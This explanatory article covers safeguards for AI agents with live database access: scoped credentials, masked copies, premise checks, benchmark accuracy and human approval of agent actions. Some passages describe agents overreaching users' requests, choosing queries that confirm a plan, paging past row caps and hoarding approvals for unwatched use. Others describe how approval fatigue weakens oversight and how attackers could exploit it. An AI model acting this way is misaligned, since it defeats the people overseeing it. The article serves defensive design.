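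The program offers ready-made requests for common tasks, such as getting all the documents attached to a shipment. In one case from the post, a customer's customs entry was failing a check. The agent looked up the latest result and the attached documents, and found that the invoice and the packing list gave different tariff codes, one for cable with connectors and the other for cable without. This took 90 seconds. Wove estimates that an engineer would previously have needed two to three hours.

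The weak point is the agent's broad access to data. Wove says its credential gives broad read access inside the company and isn't limited to one customer. It considers this acceptable for a small, trusted engineering team, but would add limits by customer and user before offering the tool to outsiders. The name check therefore mostly confirms that a column exists and doesn't establish that the agent needs it for the ticket.

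The 1,000-row cap applies to each query, so an agent could still fetch a large table page by page by changing the filter. At ten queries a second, it could read 9 million rows before a 15-minute token expired. A cap on total rows per task would be more effective, and the program already counts the rows it returns.

Wove reports that the agent has worked on production data for months and has never deleted anything. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include the number of sessions or wrong answers. The deletion claim is credible mainly because the agent has no command for deleting data.

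A format like Wove's also takes effort to build and rules out some useful queries. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views* describes a compromise for Google's hosted version of PostgreSQL, in which a view has a blank for a value such as the current user's number. The agent can write its own SQL over the view, within restrictions that Google enforces, and the application fills in the blank after checking who the user is. Google recommends this for model-written SQL, since even a well-meant question can produce a query that is too broad. The agent keeps most of the flexibility of SQL but can't change the user's number, even if a customer's note contains instructions to do so.

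### Copies instead of live data

A company can also keep the agent away from live data altogether. In *Giving Claude Code read-only access to my self-hosted install?*, the owner of a web forum asked the makers of Discourse, the software it runs on, about giving an agent read-only access. They replied that the agent could still read private messages, scrambled passwords and API keys. Exposed API keys are particularly serious, as with the stray token at PocketOS. They said the safest option was a duplicate site without sensitive data, and that Discourse's own security policy bars language models from its production databases.

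The duplicate has drawbacks, according to the same reply, because somebody has to maintain it and keep its configuration matched to production, and some faults appear only in production. A copy made last night also doesn't contain an invoice that failed this morning.

Newer tools reduce this delay. Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, lets customers create a branch, or separate copy, on demand. Neon's *Data anonymization* describes a beta feature that masks personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers when a customer creates or updates the branch. But resetting a masked branch brings back the original data, and Neon warns that the customer then has to run the masking again. An agent that connects between the reset and the new masking would see real records. Neon masks data with PostgreSQL Anonymizer, an extension that can also keep a masked copy up to date with the original,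 but the PostgreSQL announcement of that feature warned against using it in production.

Masking works best on columns with a predictable format, such as phone numbers, and is much harder on free text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

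Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their real name are probably easier to identify than most. But their agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Support messages can be just as revealing, for example when a customer mentions her job, her town and a delayed wedding order. A company can delete all free text from the copy, but then the copy won't reproduce faults that the text causes.

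Copies are therefore a good default for developing and testing code, where any realistic records will do. For a ticket about one customer's current invoices, a narrow view of the live data is more useful because it is more up to date, and it may expose less than a full copy with imperfect masking.

### When can a company skip approval of each query?

Having a person approve each query makes sense only if a query could do something that the person who approved the task had not accepted. In the PostgreSQL example, the agent's own credential doesn't allow such a query. At worst, the agent could reveal the error codes, amounts, dates and email domain on one customer's failed invoices. Whoever added that customer to the task table has already accepted this risk, so a second person's review of each query would cause delay and prevent almost nothing.

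An agent's database access is limited to one task only if the agent has no write rights, can see only the rows and columns the task needs, and can't reach another credential. A structured request format or one of Google's views can provide the same protection if it limits rows and columns as tightly. Time limits and row caps also help by stopping an agent from overloading the database.

Read-only access, a replica, a short-lived token and a row cap can't replace approval, even together, because none of them restricts whose data the agent reads. Wove's agent has all of these except the replica, and it could still look up a customer unrelated to the ticket. Requiring approval for each lookup would be a poor remedy, since a person would have to judge every step of a 90-second investigation. Limiting the agent to one customer would be better, and Wove already plans to do this before releasing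 the tool to outsiders.

Some tasks need data from every customer, such as counting the invoices that failed this week. A view that returns only totals is enough for many of these tasks and doesn't show any individual record. If the agent has to read individual records across all customers, row limits can't separate the relevant ones from the rest, and the case for having a person check the query first is stronger.

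Changes to live data need a separate decision, because limits on what an agent can read don't make an incorrect update safer. Requests for more access also need a separate decision. If an agent discovers halfway through a ticket that it needs another column, a person can approve that one addition without reading the queries that follow.

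## What can go wrong when an agent checks its assumptions against live data?

A premise check is a query that an agent runs on live data to test an assumption before it acts or writes code. Teams want these checks because code comments, tickets and documents go out of date, as Amazon found when an AI tool took advice from an outdated wiki. If a ticket depends on every customer having an email address, an agent can count the customers without one in a few seconds. An engineer could do the same, but she would have to request access and write the query, so she may rely on memory instead.

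A premise check can lead an agent to write harmful code if the query returns a wrong answer. This risk exists even though premise checks need only read access and so seem good candidates for light review.

### Intercom's production console

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to a console on its live application. Code entered in the console runs inside the application and can read its data. Intercom describes the limits on this access in a March 2026 post. The code runs only against a read replica and can't reach certain critical tables. Claude has to load the safety documentation before it can use the console, and it has to check the data models, which describe what each table holds, before every query. Users sign in through Okta, and an audit trail records what they run.

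The post reports "No issues so far" but doesn't say how many queries Claude had run or whether anyone had checked the answers. Brian Scanlan, who built the console, gives more detail in *Brian Scanlan*, an interview on the On Rails podcast. He had been copying code from Claude into the console and pasting the results back, and decided to remove himself from the process. He says Claude often sends invalid code. This is fairly harmless because the code fails and Claude can try again. Valid code that answers the wrong question is more dangerous because it produces no error.

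Scanlan checked the usage figures and found that none of the top five users were engineers. They included design managers, product leaders and customer support staff, and were running hundreds of queries. Intercom had locked its support team out of the console years earlier, as the company grew. Scanlan says the new users were already allowed to see this data, but they now look at it far more often, so detecting misuse has become more important. He doubts that Intercom's head of product would know that answering some questions required access to production.

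GitLab's approvers expect a reason for each request, but a product manager who doesn't know she is reaching production can't give one. If she can't read the code, she also won't notice that it left out half the customers. Intercom's replica, blocked tables and audit trail protect the data without her help, but they don't check the answer. Someone who can read the code should therefore check any result that will lead to a product change. For common questions, an engineer can review a ready-made query once for everyone to use.

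Read-only access was enough for Ring's employee to spy on customers, though Scanlan argues that very little can go wrong when people have a read-only view of production. Intercom's sign-in and audit trail would at least make such snooping easier to trace.

### When zero rows doesn't mean zero cases

Suppose a ticket asks an agent to simplify some billing code. The ticket assumes that no customer has two active subscriptions, so the new code can fetch one subscription per customer instead of a list. The agent checks the assumption first:

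```sql
SELECT customer_id, count(*)
FROM subscriptions
WHERE status = 'active'
GROUP BY customer_id
HAVING count(*) > 1;
```

The agent's query for customers with more than one active subscription returns zero rows, so the agent reports that the assumption holds and rewrites the code. But the query could have missed such customers for several reasons. If 12 customers do have two active subscriptions, the new code would bill each of them for only one.

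Row-level security may hide rows that contradict the agent's assumption. If the agent's role can see only the customer named in a ticket, its query checks only that customer. Setting `row_security` to `off` in PostgreSQL causes an error whenever a policy would apply, which warns the agent that rows may be hidden, but the policy stays in force. To check every customer, the agent needs a role with wider access or a view that returns only totals.

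The replica may also be behind the live database. A delay of a second rarely matters, but a replica can fall hours behind, like the copy GitLab's engineer was trying to repair in 2017. The agent should record the delay with the result and, if the delay is long, wait or ask someone to run the query on the live database.

Many applications mark a deleted record and leave it out of ordinary queries instead of erasing it. If a customer's second subscription is marked this way, an agent working through the application won't see it, but a nightly billing job that reads the table directly may still charge for it. The agent should run the query both with and without the records marked as deleted.

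A missing value can remove every result. Say the agent wants to ignore test accounts and adds this condition:

```sql
AND customer_id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM test_accounts)
```

If one row in `test_accounts` has no customer number, the database stores NULL there, meaning "unknown". To check whether customer 17 is absent from the list, the database compares 17 with every entry. The result of comparing 17 with NULL is also unknown, so the condition is never true for any customer, and the query returns nothing. Writing the condition with `NOT EXISTS` avoids this.

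The agent may also be searching for the wrong value. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, give the example of a query that looks for "CA" in a database that spells out the names of states. They propose that databases explain empty results to agents. Until databases do this, an agent can learn more by asking for counts:

```sql
SELECT count(*) AS subscriptions,
       count(DISTINCT customer_id) AS customers
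FROM subscriptions
WHERE status = 'active';
```

If the two numbers match, no customer in the visible data has two active subscriptions. The numbers also show how much data the query covered. Suppose the company has 48,000 active subscriptions and 47,988 customers who hold them:

| What happened | First query | Subscriptions counted | Customers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query saw everything | 12 rows | 48,000 | 47,988 |
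| A row policy hid all but one customer | 0 rows | 1 | 1 |
| `NOT IN` met a NULL | 0 rows | 0 | 0 |
| The table stores "ACTIVE", not "active" | 0 rows | 0 | 0 |
| The 12 extra subscriptions have a deletion mark | 0 rows | 47,988 | 47,988 |
| The 12 extra subscriptions haven't reached the replica | 0 rows | 47,988 | 47,988 |

A count of 1 or 0 is obviously wrong for a company of this size. Counts affected by deleted records or replica delay look normal, so the agent still has to check for those problems separately.

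Even a correct result describes only the moment of the query. If the agent checks on Tuesday and the new code ships on Thursday, a customer can take out a second subscription on Wednesday. Running the query again just before release shortens the gap but doesn't close it. The database can enforce the rule permanently:

```sql
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX one_active_subscription
  ON subscriptions (customer_id)
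  WHERE status = 'active';
```

PostgreSQL fails to create this index if any customer already has two active subscriptions, and row policies don't hide any rows from that check. Once the index exists, PostgreSQL rejects every attempt to add a second active subscription for the same customer. The index is a change to the live database, so it needs whatever review such changes normally get. Engineers also have to make sure the application can handle a rejected subscription without showing the customer an error page.

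### What a sample can rule out

A full check of a very large table may exceed the time limit, so an agent may look at a sample instead. Suppose a company has 50 million customers. The agent picks 1,000 at random, looks up all their subscriptions and finds nobody with two.

An agent might check a random sample of 1,000 customers out of 50 million and find none with two subscriptions. If a share *p* of all customers has two, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. At 95% confidence, the sample therefore rules out only shares above about 0.3%, so as many as 150,000 customers could still have two subscriptions. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit. With 100,000 customers in the sample, the limit falls to 0.003%, or 1,500 customers. Sampling can show that such customers are rare, but code that breaks for any of them is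 safe only if there are none.

The agent also has to sample the right thing. If it picks 1,000 random rows from a subscriptions table, it will almost never pick two that belong to the same customer. With 50 million subscriptions in the table, the sample would contain such a pair only about 1% of the time, even if every customer had two subscriptions.

The first 1,000 rows that a query returns are whichever rows the database reaches first, often the oldest, rather than a random sample. If a fault began creating duplicate subscriptions last month, the first page of results may contain only customers who joined ten years ago. An agent using a tool with a row cap, such as Wove's, could easily mistake that page for a fair sample.

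A better solution is for a scheduled job to count the whole table at a quiet time and give the agent the exact total.

### How often do models write the wrong query?

Researchers measure this by asking models questions about a database and comparing the results of their queries with reference answers. BIRD, the best-known test of this kind, uses large databases with messy contents. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports its 2026 scores, and BIRD publishes a score for data engineers and database students. *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, as an agent that could explore the database before answering. It used BIRD questions and easier ones about databases published after the model's training.

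Other tests try to resemble company work more closely. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses databases that often have over 1,000 columns. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, spread the data for each question over several databases and made it inconsistent, as they had found it in six companies. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *SynthCorp*, simulated whole companies, including their policy memos and outdated copies of tables.

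| Test | Who answered | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Data engineers and students | 93.0% | BIRD |
| BIRD | Gemini-SQL2 | 80.0% | The Decoder |
| BIRD | GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | The Decoder |
| BIRD training questions | Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 77.3% | Memon and colleagues |
| New, easier questions | Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 97.4% | Memon and colleagues |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Highest-scoring system | 90.3% | XLANG Lab |
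| Several inconsistent databases | Best of three agents | 57% | Ma and colleagues |
| Simulated companies | Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 88.8% | Zhang and colleagues |

The reference answers are also unreliable. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports that experts found errors in 52.8% of a subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples they could check. After they corrected a sample of BIRD questions, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, while some other systems' scores fell. Zhang and colleagues also found that more than half of Opus 5.5's failures on their test came from differences in format. Counting those answers as correct raises its score to 94%.

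Models may also have memorised the public tests. Memon and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 could reproduce 48% to 92% of the reference queries word for word, depending on the test, without seeing the database's structure. But its accuracy held up when they renamed every table and column, so memorisation doesn't explain most of its success as an agent.

Most premise checks are simpler than these test questions, so 97% is probably a better guide than 57%. That is still low for a check that nobody reviews. If a change depends on five independent checks, each with a 97% chance of being right, all five are right only about 86% of the time.

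One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks closely resembles a premise check that goes wrong. They asked Opus 5.5 how many Bronze loyalty members a coffee chain had on 21 August. On 26 August, the simulated company moved some members to other tiers, overwriting the old values. Opus 5.5 used the current tiers in all 12 runs and answered 880, but the correct number was 826. In two runs it found a table of past tiers but didn't query it. The queries ran without error, and the other seven figures in each answer were correct.

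Failures like this come more from misunderstanding the data than from bad SQL. *EntSQL* (2026), a test built around company documents, attributes many failures to wrong filters and another 14.4% to the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or business unit. Table definitions alone don't show whether "active" includes customers on a free trial. On the simulated companies, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% with only the table definitions. Adding the most relevant document raised its score to 71.2%, and letting it search for more documents raised the score further.

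The remedy is to give agents the company's definitions and keep them up to date. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) goes further by having the model choose from approved definitions while ordinary code writes the SQL. Over 114 runs on 38 insurance questions, this system gave no wrong answers and refused once. A model that wrote its own SQL from the table definitions gave 29 wrong answers on the same questions, and seven more of its results matched the correct answer only by coincidence. Ai acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having code write the SQL, because only the first system had the approved definitions.

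No benchmark score shows how often hidden rows mislead an agent. According to *GROUND* (2026), the standard tests don't focus on required filters or row-level security. A company can test this itself by adding a duplicate subscription to a copy of its database, hiding it with a row policy and checking whether the agent reports that there are no duplicates.

### Load from exploratory queries

An agent rarely runs just one query. Liu and colleagues recorded OpenAI's o3 model attempting each of 22 tasks twice, with every task combining data from two databases. It ran an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt, many of them to find out which tables existed and what their columns held. When the researchers told it where to find the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38. In a separate test, they had a smaller model attempt each question 50 times and found that often no more than 10–20%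 of the steps in the resulting queries were distinct.

*Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) describes an agent looking for late deliveries. The agent searches for tables with "delivery" or "delay" in their names and looks at their columns. It guesses that the delay is the actual arrival time minus the expected one and runs a query to test the guess. If the result looks unhelpful, it tries another table. Each query is small, but many agents doing this at once can put a significant load on the database.

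The number of queries that agents send can grow quickly. MotherDuck's *Agents Don't Query Like Humans Do* compares queries that people wrote in its web interface with queries that agents sent through its tool server. Agents ran 29 times as many queries as people in the latest month, up from 6 times two months earlier. The median gap between queries was 4 seconds for agents and 60 seconds for people. But the median agent query read only 7,000 rows, compared with 200,000 for people. MotherDuck sells a database that it promotes for this kind of work. Its customers also mostly analyse data, so a live payments system might see a different pattern.

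A read replica keeps most of this load off the database that serves customers. But a long query on a PostgreSQL replica can conflict with incoming changes, and PostgreSQL then either cancels the query or delays the changes. If it delays them, one agent's query makes the replica less current for every other agent, and their checks can miss recent records.

Capping the number of queries per task reduces the load, as does saving a description of the tables so that each agent doesn't have to rediscover them. The load also depends on the model. On the simulated companies, one version of DeepSeek made 26.5 tool calls per question, compared with 10.2 for Opus 5.5, and was less accurate. Liu and colleagues also suggest that an agent attach a short statement of purpose to its queries, which the database can use to determine which ones need a complete answer. A reviewer could use the same statement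 to see what the agent was trying to find out.

### Personal data in the model's context

Everything a query returns becomes part of the model's context, the text it receives as input. If an agent lists the 12 customers with two subscriptions by name and email address, those details go to whoever runs the model, which for most companies is an outside supplier. Memon and colleagues note that the questions can be sensitive too, such as when an employee asks about a named customer's debts.

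The data may then spread further. Intercom copies full transcripts of its Claude Code sessions to cloud storage to study how people use the agent. At the end of each session, a smaller Claude model reads the whole transcript and posts any problems it finds to a chat channel. Intercom replaces the employee's username with a code, but that doesn't hide a customer's email address in a query result. Scanlan admits that "there's only so much anonymization you can do". He says Intercom doesn't collect the sessions of some teams, such as legal and finance.

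If a company later has to delete a customer's data, privacy law may require it to search the supplier's systems, the stored transcripts and the chat channel as well as its own database.

The simplest remedy is for queries to return as little data as possible, which also reduces the opportunity for prompt injection. The counting query above returns only two numbers, which are enough to answer the question and contain no personal data. If the agent needs to examine the 12 cases, customer numbers are usually enough. The company can also remove query results from transcripts before storing them, and delete the transcripts after a few weeks.

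Running a model on the company's own computers keeps the data in-house, but small models make more mistakes. Memon and colleagues had a small local model answer the questions it was confident about and pass the rest to Opus 5.5. On the new, easier questions, the local model handled nearly half, and the combined accuracy was about the same as that of Opus 5.5 alone. The supplier still receives the remaining questions, so a company with very sensitive data would have to decide which ones to send based on their content rather than the model's confidence.

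### Queries chosen to confirm a plan

An agent that has already planned a change may run only queries that are likely to support it. To check that no customer has duplicate subscriptions, it might look only at customers who joined this year, find no duplicates and report that the assumption holds. The query would be correct and its result true, but the agent would not have checked customers who joined earlier.

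Scanlan describes a related problem from an on-call weekend at Intercom. An alarm went off because customers seemed to be sending fewer messages. Claude proposed several plausible causes, including code changes from the day before. The engineer on call, whom Scanlan rates as one of the company's best with AI, more or less accepted one of them. Nobody had first checked whether the data behind the alarm was complete. Scanlan looked into it a few hours later and found that the drop wasn't real, because the monitoring service had been slow to update its figures.

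One remedy is to have the agent write down, before it runs the query, which result would prove the assumption wrong. Another is to have someone else write the check from the ticket alone, without seeing the planned code. If a second agent does this, it should use a different model to avoid shared mistakes.

The agent should also put the query and its blind spots in the change request, so that a reviewer can run it again:

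```
Assumption:    No customer has two active subscriptions
Disproved if:  There are more subscriptions than customers
Query:         SELECT count(*), count(DISTINCT customer_id)
               FROM subscriptions
               WHERE status = 'active' AND deleted_at IS NULL;
Result:        47,988 subscriptions, 47,988 customers
Run on:        Read replica, 3 December, 14:05 UTC, 2 seconds behind
Row policies:  None applied
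Blind spots:   Leaves out subscriptions marked as deleted
Other queries: 11, listed in the session log
```

A reviewer who knows that the nightly billing job ignores deletion marks can remove the deletion-mark condition from the query, run it again and find the 12 customers. If the change request had said only "verified against production", she would have had no reason to look. The list of the agent's other queries shows her whether it tried several checks and reported only the one that suited its plan.

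The software around the agent should fill in the time, the replica's delay and the row policies, because a model can get them wrong. The reviewer also needs access to all the data the question covers, because if the same row policy applies to her, she will get the same misleading zero.

Jin and Zhu's search for errors in benchmarks shows that this method works in practice. Their agent tested each reference answer with small queries and logged the purpose and result of each query. Experts then reviewed the errors it reported and confirmed 83% of them on BIRD and 89% on Spider 2.0-Snow. The agent saved the experts a great deal of searching, but they still had to reject more than one in ten of its reports.

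### From checking a fault to repairing it

Suppose the agent does find the 12 customers. It could make the ticket's assumption true by cancelling each one's second subscription, but it would be changing customers' data to fit a mistaken ticket. One customer may have clicked the button twice by accident, while another may run two shops and want a subscription for each. The database may not show which is which.

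When a check disproves an assumption, the agent should stop and return the ticket to the person who wrote it. The new code may need to allow for two subscriptions, in which case the data needs no repair. The credential the agent uses for these checks should be read-only, so that any repair requires a separate request. Intercom's console, for example, blocks writes. Scanlan isn't opposed to allowing writes in principle, but says nobody has needed them yet. If people need to make the same change repeatedly, he would rather build a dedicated tool that checks each request than let Claude write to the database freely.

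A repair also has to recheck its assumptions, because the data may have changed since the first check. Say the company contacts the 12 customers and seven confirm that the second subscription was a mistake. The repair should list those seven subscriptions, require that each is still active and undo everything if the number of changed rows isn't seven. If one customer has cancelled in the meantime, the repair changes nothing, and someone can find out why before trying again.

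## How much protection does human approval of agent actions give?

Suppose the agent that found the double subscriptions proposes to cancel the seven that customers called mistakes. The company requires a person's consent for every change to live data, so the agent's software stops and shows an engineer the command, with buttons to allow or refuse it. How well this protects customers depends on what she can learn from the screen and how many similar screens she has already clicked through that day.

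### What the approver has to judge

The approver has to decide whether the command does what the agent's summary describes, whether it changes the right seven subscriptions, and whether the company could undo the change. The text of the command helps only with the first decision, and only if she reads SQL well. She can't tell from a list of seven subscription numbers whether one belongs to the customer with two shops.

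Shell commands are no easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the file contains run. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

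Better displays of an agent's work seem to help approvers only a little. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for checking a web-browsing agent's work that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster than with the old display but were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The test was too small to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy, but a tidy summary may still persuade an approver without helping her check anything.

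### Why a routine prompt protects less

The problem is older than agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) traces it to the "ironies of automation" described by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that people monitor a reliable machine less closely, and described automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Research on browser warnings found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. The same effect with agents' approval requests is usually called approval fatigue.

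Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The share of dangerous requests that people refuse would be a more useful measure.

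Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%.

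Engineers protecting their own company's database would probably do better than these testers, who had no real data to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, although people who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts sooner.

A different experiment gave a much higher figure. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches. They faced only 18 prompts, each in plain language, so they had little time to tire and could understand what they were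 approving. Even so, about a third let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of fatigue. Together they suggest that human approval might stop anywhere from 5% to 60% of bad actions, depending on the conditions. A company that relies on human approval should test where its own approvers fall in that range. It can use Anthropic's method of occasionally showing them a fake dangerous request that won't run even if approved.

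Approvers' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a fault. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the misses for which they gave a confidence rating, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. If an approver accepts a change to customers' subscriptions in two seconds, the company has reason to doubt that she read it.

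A visible failure makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 faults when the faulty task came immediately after one that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but the result fits what software practitioners report about themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

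### How many requests can a person review?

If a company has 40 agents and each makes 60 requests an hour, they make 2,400 requests an hour in total. At 20 seconds per request, reviewing one hour's requests takes more than 13 hours of work. If only 2% need approval, reviewing those 48 requests takes 16 minutes.

The 20 seconds is an assumption. Yan's participants took about 8 seconds per prompt, but they were judging everyday actions, and they let through two-fifths of the ones they should have blocked. An engineer who opens the ticket and checks seven customers' records might need five minutes. The share of actions that needs approval can vary even more. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside the company. In the paper's illustration, 7.2% of Codex's actions reach outside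 its sandbox and would need a person's approval under manual review.

| Share needing approval | Requests per hour | At 8 seconds each | At 20 seconds each | At 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,400 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes | 200 hours |
| 7.2% | 173 | 23 minutes | 58 minutes | 14 hours 24 minutes |
| 2% | 48 | 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 4 hours |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 19 seconds | 48 seconds | 12 minutes |

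The 16-minute figure therefore holds only for quick decisions. If each request needs five minutes, reviewing even 2% of actions takes four reviewers working full time, and a company with one part-time reviewer can review only around 0.1%.

Filtering requests can also increase the share of dangerous ones the approver sees. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, or 2.4 out of 2,400 an hour. Someone who reviews everything will approve hundreds of harmless requests between dangerous ones. If a filter forwards only 48 requests an hour, including all the dangerous ones, one in 20 is dangerous, and the approver has a good reason to read each one. But nobody reviews the dangerous requests that the filter misses.

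Sending more requests to a person can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. By her 50th review, she catches half of the dangerous actions. When the simulated system sent her every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent her only the riskiest 64%. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect is in real people.

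An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful request among dozens of harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

### What makes an approval count

For the seven subscriptions, a useful request for approval might look like this:

```
Statement:     UPDATE subscriptions SET status = 'cancelled'
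               WHERE id IN (881, 1204, 1377, 2056, 2390, 3118, 4402)
                 AND status = 'active';
Database:      billing (production)
Rows affected: 7, listed below with customer, plan and start date
Undo:          Set the same 7 rows back to 'active'.
               Nobody can recall the cancellation emails.
Requested by:  billing-agent-4, for the engineer on the ticket
Approver:      Any billing engineer except her
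Expires:       After one use, or after 15 minutes
```

The approval has to cover this exact statement. If the engineer agrees only to "fix the duplicate subscriptions", the agent can add an eighth customer afterwards. The software should therefore store the text she approved and run that stored copy. When the command runs a script, the approval has to cover the script's contents too, or the agent could edit the file between the approval and the run.

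The list of affected rows lets the reviewer judge the effect without working it out from the SQL. The software, not the model, should produce the list by running a read-only query with the same conditions. If the agent had left out the clause that picks the subscriptions, the reviewer would see 48,000 rows where she expected seven.

Approvals need to expire because the data may change before the command runs. A short time limit also prevents an agent from collecting unused approvals and acting on them later, when nobody is watching.

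The approver should also be someone other than the engineer who directed the agent. That engineer wrote or accepted the ticket, so she probably shares any mistaken assumptions in it, and she wants to finish the job. Because the agent works on her instructions, letting her approve its actions turns a two-person rule into a one-person rule. Companies need to state explicitly that she can't be the approver, which Amazon didn't do when it announced mandatory peer review after the Kiro outage.

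### GitHub's rule for its coding agent

GitHub has built this last condition into its product. Its Copilot agent can write code and open a pull request, a proposed set of changes that needs approval before it joins the main code. Many companies require at least one approval from somebody other than the author. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a user's approval of a Copilot pull request "won't count toward the required number", and another reviewer has to approve it. A fuller version of GitHub's guidance specifies that this applies to the person who asked Copilot for the change. Microsoft's older *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* says the rule is meant to ensure an independent review.

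This special rule for agents gives their code the same protection as engineers' code. It discounts the approval of the engineer who asked Copilot for a change, even though she didn't open the pull request. When an engineer writes a change herself and a colleague approves it, two people have been involved. Without the rule, she could have Copilot write the change and approve it alone. The rule applies only where a repository already requires approvals, so it adds no protection at a company that lets engineers merge their own work.

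GitHub is also stricter about running automated workflows, which may have access to secret keys, on Copilot's changes. By default, they don't run until a person allows them.

Since September 2026, Copilot can also be the reviewer. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number and limit it to certain files. The option is off by default. Copilot's approval lapses if someone adds new code afterwards, as a human reviewer's does. GitHub doesn't say in the announcement whether Copilot's approval can count on a pull request that Copilot opened. If it can, a repository that requires one approval could accept code that no second person has read.

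### Approving plans and setting rules in advance

A person can approve an agent's plan once, before the agent starts, instead of approving each command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission prompts. Users may reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they spot a danger, but they are at least reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar move away from simple yes-or-no prompts across the major agent platforms. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can hand an action back to a person, who may change its details before it runs. Approving a plan protects the data only if the software restricts the agent to that plan, for example by issuing a credential that can cancel only the seven subscriptions the plan covers.

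Users can also write standing rules, but in Yan's experiment, people who did so blocked less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action, by about 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The 35 participants who wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. These participants were ordinary consumers, and a security team writing rules for a database might choose "ask" less often.

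### Meta's agents for data access

Meta has gone further and lets agents handle part of the access process itself. In August 2025, Meta described a design for its data warehouse, which holds data for analysis and is separate from the live databases behind its apps. Suppose an analyst at Meta wants to look at a restricted table. The process works roughly like this:

1. The system blocks her query. It already knows who she is and which table she wanted, and it passes this on to an agent that works for data users.
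2. The user's agent suggests alternatives, such as a less restricted table or a version of her query that leaves out the restricted columns.
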